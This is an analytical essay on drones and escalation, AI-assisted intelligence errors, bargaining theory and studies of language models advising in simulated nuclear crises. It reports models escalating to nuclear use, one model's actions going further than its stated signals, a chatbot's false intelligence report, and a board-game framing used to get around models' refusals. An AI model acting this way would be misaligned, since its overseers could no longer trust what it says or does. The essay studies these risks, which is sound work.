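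Leaders have also held back after losing crews. In October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. President Kennedy did not retaliate, though he said he would strike the missile sites if they fired on more aircraft. In 1969 North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane with 31 Americans aboard, and President Nixon assembled a large force but never used it. In both cases retaliation could have started a far larger war. The players in Lin-Greenberg's games, by contrast, were military planners facing an invented country, and they did not have to answer for the consequences.

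The loss of an aircraft can bring a violent response even when the crew survives. In February 2018 Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 whose pilot survived, and Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in response. The F-16 was on a raid that Israel had launched after an Iranian drone entered its airspace. The drone's entry thus led to the loss of a crewed aircraft within hours. Experiments about a single lost aircraft do not cover this kind of sequence.

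The 2015 shootdowns remain the clearest comparison because they involved the same two states and happened only a month apart. But Russia could deny owning the drone, which it could hardly do with a jet and a dead pilot, and Turkey had already fired once before the second incident. The difference in Russia's response fits Lin-Greenberg's argument, but the comparison does not show how much of that difference was due to the jet having a crew.

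### Why machines draw more fire

If leaders know that a rival will tolerate losing a drone, they have less reason to avoid shooting at it. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make military confrontations more frequent but each one less likely to escalate.

To test whether officers shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft, he asked 78 of them for the strongest response they would consider appropriate to an armed aircraft that was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and not answering the radio. He told half of them it was a Shahed 129 drone and the other half it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet. Twenty of the 39 officers facing the drone would have shot it down, against four of the 39 facing the jet. Most of those facing the jet, 82 per cent, would have gone no further than sending fighters to intercept it. In the CNAS survey, 72 per cent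 of the American public approved of shooting down a rival's drone over disputed territory, and 45 per cent approved of shooting down a crewed aircraft.

Part of the reason is that nobody dies when a drone is shot down. But the lack of a crew also seems to have changed how Lin-Greenberg's officers judged the danger, although the two aircraft behaved in the same way. In written explanations, 59 per cent of those facing the drone mentioned hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36 per cent of those facing the jet. A wargame about a similar intrusion produced the same contrast. Teams facing a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, had a broken radio or wanted to defect. Teams facing a drone were quicker to see an attack, and one joked about a "turkey shoot", although a drone can also stray or lose its data link.

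Events over NATO territory in September 2025 followed this pattern. *Ed Arnold comments on the consequence of Russian drones violating Polish airspace* cited early reports of 19 Russian drones over Poland and up to four interceptions. It was the first time Poland had shot down Russian drones over its territory since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Polish F-16 and Dutch F-35 fighters took part, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy institute. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty and said that Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, but not on the brink of war. When three crewed Russian fighters entered Estonia's airspace the same month, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

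The comparison is imperfect because a fighter pilot can see an interceptor and turn back, while most attack drones cannot. Shooting a drone down may be the only way to stop it. Still, NATO forces were willing to destroy Russian machines, and the fighting did not spread.

Fortune (2026) counted 18 Russian violations of NATO airspace in 2025, up from six the year before. In November 2026 NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Later that month two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland, and the Polish prime minister called this a likely provocation (PBS News, *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace*, 2026). Four days later Vivdych (2026) reported in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* that Poland's military had authorised its forces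 to shoot down another drone but held its fire when the drone turned east.

Ivasiv's *Managing the Skies* (2026) describes NATO's approach as "managed ambiguity". Governments intercept, protest and classify the event as an incident, which keeps most violations from becoming alliance crises. This supports the idea of restraint, but it also lets Russia keep testing the alliance with few consequences. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* warns that military friction, deliberate signals and civilian drone flights increasingly overlap, which makes governments more likely to misjudge what they see.

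### Sending people to be believed

Having a crew aboard can protect an aircraft, since rivals shoot at drones more readily. In Lin-Greenberg's reconnaissance exercise, four of the seven teams thought the enemy was more likely to fire on a drone, and that belief helped persuade one of them to send a crewed aircraft as well.

A crew can also make a threat easier to believe. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times about another exercise, in which players planned a show of force after a hostile state had launched an intercontinental missile. They could send a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed aircraft with similar abilities. Some chose the bomber because it put "skin in the game". By risking its own pilots, a government shows its rival that it cares about the outcome and would probably retaliate if they were hurt, which it can't show by sending a drone it could lose calmly.

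Many teams asked to send both, the bomber to show resolve and the drone to show capability. The political scientist Amy Zegart has argued that cheap weapons such as drones can also make threats more credible, because a country can keep using them for a long time without exhausting itself or its voters. Her argument fits a threat to keep up a campaign of strikes, but putting a crew at risk seems to be stronger evidence that a country would defend an ally despite heavy losses.

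### More incidents, each less dangerous

Whether drones make escalation less common overall depends on two numbers: how many incidents happen, and how many of them escalate. Suppose two rivals have two incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating:

2 × 0.10 = 0.2 expected escalations a year

With drones they have ten incidents, each with a 3 per cent chance:

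10 × 0.03 = 0.3 expected escalations a year

Each incident is now less than a third as likely to escalate, but escalations happen 50 per cent more often. With the risk at 3 per cent per incident, drones would reduce the number of escalations only if the rivals had six or fewer incidents a year.

The severity of escalations also matters. If an escalation that begins with crewed aircraft does 100 units of harm on average, and one that begins with drones does 50, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for crewed aircraft and 0.3 × 50 = 15 for drones, so drones do less harm. But if each incident also does one unit of harm apart from any escalation, the totals become 22 for crewed aircraft and 25 for drones, and the order reverses again. Small changes in these invented numbers can change which does less harm.

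In a review for the *Journal of Peace Research*, Alnajar criticizes Lin-Greenberg's book for never doing this calculation. He writes that its evidence concerns one incident at a time, but its policy advice reads as if drones changed whole conflicts. He notes that Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones leave rivals fewer settlements that both would prefer to fighting. Yet Lin-Greenberg omits this from his caveats when he suggests that governments reconsider restrictions on drone exports. Alnajar says drones may produce more low-level violence rather than less conflict.

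The criticism is fair, but nobody has the figures to settle the matter. The wargames do not show the risk per incident, because even if a quarter of all teams that lost a drone would recommend a strike, four teams in a row would still show restraint about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The rise in violations of NATO airspace does not show how many incidents drones add, because Russia already had drones in the quieter year and the count includes other aircraft. Lin-Greenberg does not claim that drones prevent war. His publisher says the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people think, which goes further than the evidence.

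The calculation also assumes that one incident does not affect the next. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to bring stronger responses once the losses start to hamper a country's operations. A country with a small fleet would reach that point sooner. The tenth loss in a year might then carry a much higher risk than the first. The risk could instead fall if both governments learned to treat drone losses as routine.

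### When the machine kills, or decides

In January 2024 an Iranian-built drone hit a barracks at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three people (FPRI, 2025). Within a week the United States bombed Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Neither reason for restraint applied, because the United States had a threat to stop and deaths to avenge.

Lin-Greenberg's book also argues that a drone attack offends a state's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and so provokes it less. The response to the Tower 22 attack is consistent with this, because a crewed attack might have provoked a larger one. But Alnajar notes that the book's case studies end in May 2022. They leave out Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian cities and most of Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2024, and the book gives only one sentence to Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel that April, although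 drones did much of the killing in these conflicts.

A country that loses an autonomous weapon seems to have much the same reasons for restraint as one that loses a remotely piloted drone. The wargame players cared that nobody was aboard, and their reasons did not depend on whether someone was flying the aircraft remotely. A country with many cheap autonomous aircraft might even be able to lose more of them before the losses become serious. However, the experiments that tested this question in a military setting used only American participants. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times that a retired Chinese officer he had met spoke about drones and crews much as American officers do, which is encouraging but is evidence from only one conversation.

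The findings are harder to extend to the country that encounters such a weapon. Since March 2026, drones have repeatedly entered the airspace of the Baltic states and Finland. Many appear to be Ukrainian drones that Russia has diverted or disrupted, according to the Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* (2026). A government that finds one overhead may not know who sent it or whether anyone meant it to be there. If the drone were an autonomous weapon, the government would also find it hard to check an owner's claim that it had malfunctioned. If the weapon had already killed someone, as an AI system kills sailors in one wargame's script, the government would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether the attack was deliberate.

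Autonomy on the defending side removes a different safeguard, which is officers' reluctance to kill a pilot by mistake. Because of that risk, the officers who faced a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations and mostly preferred to intercept it. An air-defence system that fires by itself would hold fire in such a case only if its designers had built it to tell a crewed aircraft from a drone and to wait.

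## AI intelligence and leaders' estimates of the odds

The officers in Lin-Greenberg's experiments could trust what they read because he had written the scenario. Real leaders depend on intelligence services, which now use AI to find and interpret information. Like the commander facing the enemy battery, they may attack because an analyst has raised the estimated chance of success, whether or not the analyst is right. AI can therefore change a decision without reducing the danger to anyone or making leaders more willing to take risks.

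Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, cite reports that a security consultancy, and contractors working with American special forces, have tested software that predicts adversaries' attacks. Erskine and Miller think such systems will inevitably advise governments directly on whether to go to war. For now, AI contributes to that decision mostly indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence.

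### From raw data to a briefing

Intelligence begins as raw material such as satellite images, intercepted calls and shipping records. People or software make it readable, for example by translating a call or marking the vehicles in an image. An analyst combines the pieces, draws a conclusion and writes a report, which a commander's staff may shorten for a briefing. At every step, someone can leave out a doubt that was there before.

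In an invented case, an analyst wants to know whether a ship is carrying missile parts. Software matches a code word in an intercepted call to the ship, and the match has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 70 per cent chance that the caller was talking about some crates listed as pumps. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that the crates hold missile parts. The chance that the whole chain holds is:

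0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34

If each step passes on only its most likely answer, the commander reads that the ship is carrying missile parts. Each inference was more likely right than wrong, but together they support only about a one in three chance that the parts are on board.

An accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose software checks 10,000 ships, ten of which are smuggling weapons. It catches 95 per cent of the smugglers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the innocent ships, so it flags nine or ten smugglers and about 200 others. A flagged ship has less than a 5 per cent chance of carrying weapons. A commander who hears only that the software catches 95 per cent of smugglers could easily think a flagged ship is almost certain to be carrying them.

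People made both mistakes long before AI, and well-designed software could help prevent them by carrying the probabilities from one step to the next. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text to answer questions in words, can make the problem worse because they may give a fluent conclusion without showing its basis. Erskine and Miller stress that these models predict which words are likely, not which statements are true. In their view, the models "always make things up", and the output sometimes happens to match reality.

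That overstates the problem, since we cannot tell how often a model is right from how it produces its answers. But even a model that is usually right is risky for an analyst if its wrong answers look just like its right ones. Erskine and Miller also worry that people who think of such systems as almost human will trust them too much.

### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September.

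Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how CNN believes the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and produced a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other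 intelligence product. Because one analyst did all of this with a chatbot, colleagues may have had fewer chances to question the basis for the conclusion.

CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. Ornedo (2026) notes in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that it was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. The distinction may matter little, since a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

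*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out a larger gap in CNN's report, which does not show exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The public therefore cannot tell whether the chatbot flagged uncertainty that the analyst left out, or flagged none. Summaries of the CNN report also disagree about who caught the mistake. Schuler credits officials who re-examined the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. The Pentagon declined to discuss specific intelligence reports when Ornedo's outlet asked.

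The claim that the report almost started a war is the opinion of one anonymous source. China might only have protested, as governments have often done after worse incidents. Still, armed Americans would have boarded a ship with a Chinese crew because of a cargo that did not exist. The report would have influenced the decision by making the consequences of letting the ship go seem very serious, even if nobody's estimate of the chance of a clash with China had changed.

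Intelligence about Chinese ships was sometimes wrong before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States accused a container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," Jacquelyn Schneider told Keating. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, co-wrote the study of how willing Bush and Obama were to take risks. She said that a bad officer doesn't explain how uncertain the data are, or even ask where they came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

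Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. That may be right, but so little is known about what the analyst did that carelessness or the pressure of war would explain the incident equally well.

The military was encouraging its staff to use such tools at the time. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to put AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post. CNN found that organisations used different systems and had no single standard for checking AI output.

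IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three Democratic senators had asked for inspectors general to investigate. The senators wrote that analysts should keep AI-generated errors out of any intelligence they circulate, particularly if it could prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. They also wanted to know whether the government had kept other serious AI targeting failures from the public. Without that information, nobody outside the government can judge whether AI has made false reports more common. A fair comparison would also have to count the errors AI catches and the errors analysts make without it.

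### Prediction and judgement

The commander could not have decided whether to board the ship from an estimate alone, even a perfectly honest one. In 2022 the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay built an argument on the distinction between prediction and judgement. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as the contents of a crate, from the information one has, and "judgement" to mean deciding what matters and how bad each kind of mistake would be. When something becomes easier to get, the things people use with it tend to become more valuable. AI makes prediction easier, so they expect good data and human judgement to become more important in war.

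The ship with the crates shows what judgement adds. Suppose the commander thinks that letting a real shipment through would do 60 units of harm and boarding an innocent ship would do 40, while the right choice does none. With a 34 per cent chance that the crates hold missile parts, the expected harm is:

Boarding: 0.66 × 40 ≈ 26

Letting the ship pass: 0.34 × 60 ≈ 20

If the chance that the ship carries the suspected cargo is 34 per cent, the commander should let it pass, and should board only if the chance exceeds 40 per cent. If boarding an innocent ship could lead to a clash with a nuclear power and the commander puts that harm at 540, the chance has to exceed 90 per cent. Software that identifies cargo cannot supply these values. But if a report presents the cargo as a fact instead of a 34 per cent chance, the commander won't see that the values are needed, because a commander who is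 certain of the cargo will board at either threshold.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect armies that rely on AI to become more complicated organisations, because people have to collect the data and decide what the system should aim for. They expect rivals to try to corrupt the data and confuse human judgement. They therefore forecast wars with a great deal of friction and uncertainty, and doubt that AI will bring fast robotic victories.

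The argument's weak point is that judgement can become more valuable without anyone exercising more of it. An army short of time may act on an AI prediction as soon as it arrives. Language models also blur the distinction between prediction and judgement, because they readily produce recommendations for action as well as estimates of what is true. A commander who accepts a recommendation also accepts, perhaps without noticing, a view of which mistakes are worse.

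### Overconfidence and the bargaining theory of war

A false report can set off a single operation. Mistaken estimates can lead to a whole war, because governments decide whether to settle by judging whether a bargain looks better than fighting. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agreed on how it would end could divide whatever they are disputing to match that outcome and avoid the losses.

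In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to war, and asked why leaders fail to find them. One reason he gives is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had earlier argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength.

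Suppose countries A and B are disputing territory worth 100 units to each, and a war would do 10 units of damage to each. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war, which leaves 20 units to bargain over.

Suppose AI analysis now leads A to put its chance of winning at 65 per cent. A will refuse anything below 55. If B still thinks the chances are even, it wants at least 40, so a deal remains possible. But if B's own system has also led it to put its own chance at 65 per cent, B wants at least 55 too, and together they demand 110 when there are only 100 to divide. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 per cent.

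Cheap uncrewed weapons would reduce that margin. If war cost each side only 5, estimates adding up to more than 110 per cent would rule out a deal. A's estimate of 65 per cent would then prevent a deal even if B's estimate were accurate, because A would demand 60 and B 45. A government that expects few losses therefore has more reason to worry about overconfident intelligence, since a smaller error can lead to war.

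Whether more accurate AI makes war less likely depends on who has it. Suppose A's software finds a real weakness in B's defences that gives A a 75 per cent chance of winning, while B still believes the chances are even. At the original costs, A demands 65 and B demands 40, so bargaining fails even though A's estimate is right. They can reach a deal only if their estimates move closer together.

AI might bring rival leaders' estimates of the odds closer together. For example, both governments can analyse commercial satellite images without relying on each other's honesty. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that algorithms which reduce uncertainty are likely to support deterrence. It adds that critics often overlook how more information can ease tension.

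Telling the other side what the software found would work less well. B has little reason to believe A's claim of a 75 per cent chance, because A would say the same if it were bluffing to get a better deal. If A reveals the weakness to prove its claim, B can repair that weakness. Either side can also plant false evidence for the other's systems to find. Better analysis alone therefore does not remove the secrets or the incentive to lie.

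### Fear of a rival's AI

Leaders also have to estimate how good their rival's AI is, and they can't count it as they would count tanks. In early 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games to test how this uncertainty affects decisions. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers scripted Purple's moves so that it would escalate whatever the players did.

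CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group read an intelligence estimate that described Purple's AI capabilities, and the other read a version in which those capabilities were unknown. The briefings were otherwise identical.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, which CSIS had graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange and killed four of Green's military advisers. By the third, Purple was attacking targets across the region, including Green's satellites and early-warning radars, and threatening to use nuclear weapons.

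CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how they combined the options in the first round or in how escalatory their choices were on average. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. CSIS concluded that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy.

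The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it compared a known capability with an unknown one. It did not compare facing a rival whose AI was better than Green's with facing one whose AI was worse. CSIS recommends that future games compare different levels of AI capability. Each group also had only about 14 players, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

One difference was statistically significant. When Purple attacked across the region, players who knew about its AI chose limited strikes that left a way out of the crisis. Those who did not know chose a more aggressive response with conventional (non-nuclear) weapons. They argued that hitting harder would end the fighting sooner and make up for their lack of intelligence.

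The first round showed a hint of the same tendency. Of the uninformed players' choices, 60 per cent were of middling severity, against 36 per cent in the informed group. The informed players chose the mildest signals ten times and the uninformed players four times. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because each player made three choices. But they fit the bargaining theory, in which a government that cannot tell how strong its rival is may press harder to find out.

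Both groups of players wanted to send more reconnaissance, though some feared that Purple's automated warning system would mistake it for preparation for an attack. CSIS replies that wars are rare, so software trained on past data would rate one as unlikely. That would depend on how the software was designed, since a system built never to miss an attack will raise more false alarms. Some players also worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its models would keep giving advice based on old data. Such an attack could therefore leave Purple's leaders with worse estimates of the odds.

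James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a country losing a conventional war quickly to an opponent with better AI may come under pressure to use nuclear weapons. These games did not test that argument. The danger could arise even if no software is connected to those weapons and no one makes a mistake. The losing leaders may judge their odds correctly. If they see the loss of their army or their government as certain, a nuclear threat with a small chance of stopping the enemy may look better than waiting, much as most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents gambled to avoid a sure loss.

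Nuclear powers have accepted defeat in slow wars that did not threaten their survival, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. The CSIS players faced heavy attacks in the third round, but Green had lost only 10 per cent of its air and naval forces, and the script for Purple did not change with the quality of its AI. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about leaders who are close to defeat.

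Fear of a rival's AI could also make a country go to war sooner. Fearon's other explanation for war is that a government may be unable to promise credibly to keep a bargain. In the territorial dispute, suppose both countries expect A's AI to raise its chance of winning from 50 per cent now to 80 per cent in five years. B can expect 40 from fighting today. In five years A could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would leave B no more than 30. A might promise not to use its new strength, but nobody could make it keep its word. If B cares mainly about the long run, it will prefer to fight now, even though both governments agree on every figure.

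Both dangers would be smaller if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that AI brings friction instead of sudden shifts in power. But leaders act on what they expect, so a government that overrates its rival's AI has the same reason to strike early as one whose rival's AI really is that strong.

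## Advice from language models in a crisis

A language model's recommendations can reflect a different attitude to risk from the commander's. The commander facing the enemy battery, for example, would raid it only if the chance of success exceeded 70 per cent. Suppose the staff use a model that recommends such raids at any chance above 40 per cent. If the chance is 60 per cent, the model will recommend a raid that the commander would reject on those odds. If the staff pass on the recommendation without the odds, the commander may unknowingly take a greater risk than they would accept.

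Armed forces are already buying software that could advise them in a crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for it, including Thunderforge, which pays a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build a planning system for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The system is meant to draft plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists".

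### What moves a model towards war

A model's attitude to risk is only a pattern in its answers, which researchers can look for by changing one part of a question at a time. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) did this using prospect theory. In geopolitical scenarios, the models nearly always took more risk when the question described losses instead of gains, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. Even then, they tended to match the rival's move and almost never chose to escalate. In a civilian scenario about a championship, they chose the high-risk option equivalent to escalation 85.6 per cent of the time when facing a loss. A test about money or sport may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in a war. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (Cohen, Littor and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier measurements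 of models' risk preferences as mixed.

For *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) wrote five war scenarios, such as a pre-emptive invasion and the defence of a partner. He varied seven facts in each, with two versions of every fact, which gave 5 × 2⁷ = 640 vignettes. He put each vignette 100 times to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether it would order the intervention.

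The average answer was 35. Raising domestic support from 25 to 65 per cent added about 26 points, and a high chance of quick victory added 23. Heavy military losses, civilian deaths, economic damage and worldwide condemnation each lowered the answer by roughly 5 to 10 points. Civilian deaths had the smallest effect, though they mattered most to the Americans in Herzog's experiment on support for strikes. But the size of each effect depends on the figures Chupilkin chose. His high figure for military deaths was ten times the low one, while his high figure for civilian deaths was only twice the low one.

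Mostly the same facts influenced the advice of four other models, but how strongly that advice favored intervention overall varied widely. GPT-4o averaged 2 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39. Replacing one model with another could therefore change the advice a staff receives more than any fact in the briefing would. These models are now old, so the scores themselves matter less than the gap between them.

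### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Early alarm about models in wargames came largely from a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues. In each game, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was also the only one without training on human ratings of its answers. Readers of headlines about such games can miss how the models usually behaved. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

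In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

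Each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The models picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They were given descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne assigned to them. Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, began at 125, the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Occasionally a random accident replaced a model's action with a more violent one, and only that model could tell it was an accident.

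Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent. The exception to tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less drastic action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

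No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing or had been threatened, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Payne separated signals, in which a model announced what it would do, from actions, and so could see when the two stopped matching. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, which involved nuclear weapons, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. An officer who had learned to trust a model in minor incidents might therefore badly misjudge what it would recommend in a major one.

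GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted with it, and its opponents took advantage. Under a deadline, it made sudden nuclear attacks or threats that its opponents had not predicted. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model cautious and that the prospect of certain defeat can override this caution, but he has no access to OpenAI's training details.

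Payne acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had different stakes. GPT-5.2 played the scenarios about fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime only with a deadline, and the alliance crisis only without one. A game that ends on a fixed turn also gives the opponent no chance to retaliate afterwards, whereas a real leader would have to face what came next.

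The games also don't show whether the deadline changed GPT-5.2's attitude to risk. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) quotes the model describing its acceptance of risk as "high but rational under existential stakes". That fits prospect theory, but even a player with no taste for risk should take a small chance of avoiding defeat if defeat means losing everything.

### How much comes from the game

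League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results but at first did not get them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in which the models set their own aims and could make any move. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear weapons only once Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

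League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come more from a game's objectives than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the objectives and the free choice of moves, so they cannot say which difference mattered. If they are right, a model advising a military staff might still recommend escalation, because the staff would normally give it an objective.

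*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) has the clearest example of a game that invites escalation. The model advises a country whose leaders expect it to win. A nuclear strike guarantees victory, the enemy cannot retaliate, and the instructions do not mention civilians or morality. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs of every version. Several had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a board game.

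Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. When its country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. When the added instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter used this sensitivity to make a model more cautious. They repeated part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and lowering it from 1 to nearly zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. It also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times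 across the ten original runs. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that users without technical training can restrain a model, at least a small one. But an impatient staff could presumably write instructions that make a model bolder just as easily. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and advice that leads to less escalation is not always better. In Payne's open-ended games, for example, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to attack.

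Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games between models as wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so games between models provide data about models but reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed.

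Critics are right that Payne's results cannot predict what two presidents would do. The objection is weaker when the question is what a model would advise, because that depends on the model's own behaviour. Even so, a model playing a leader in an invented country may behave differently when answering a staff officer who has given it real documents.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes simulations of a war over Taiwan. Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and told it to weigh escalation against restraint. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional campaign, usually in a limited way, and most wars ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay does not give the figures behind these patterns, and the instruction to consider restraint may have produced some of the restraint he observed.

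### One question, five answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, using expert-written scenarios instead of games. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

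Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95 per cent comes from what each study counted. The two players in Payne's games made about 31 choices per game between them. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. A small risk in each answer can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scenarios, the objectives and the way each side reacted to the other.

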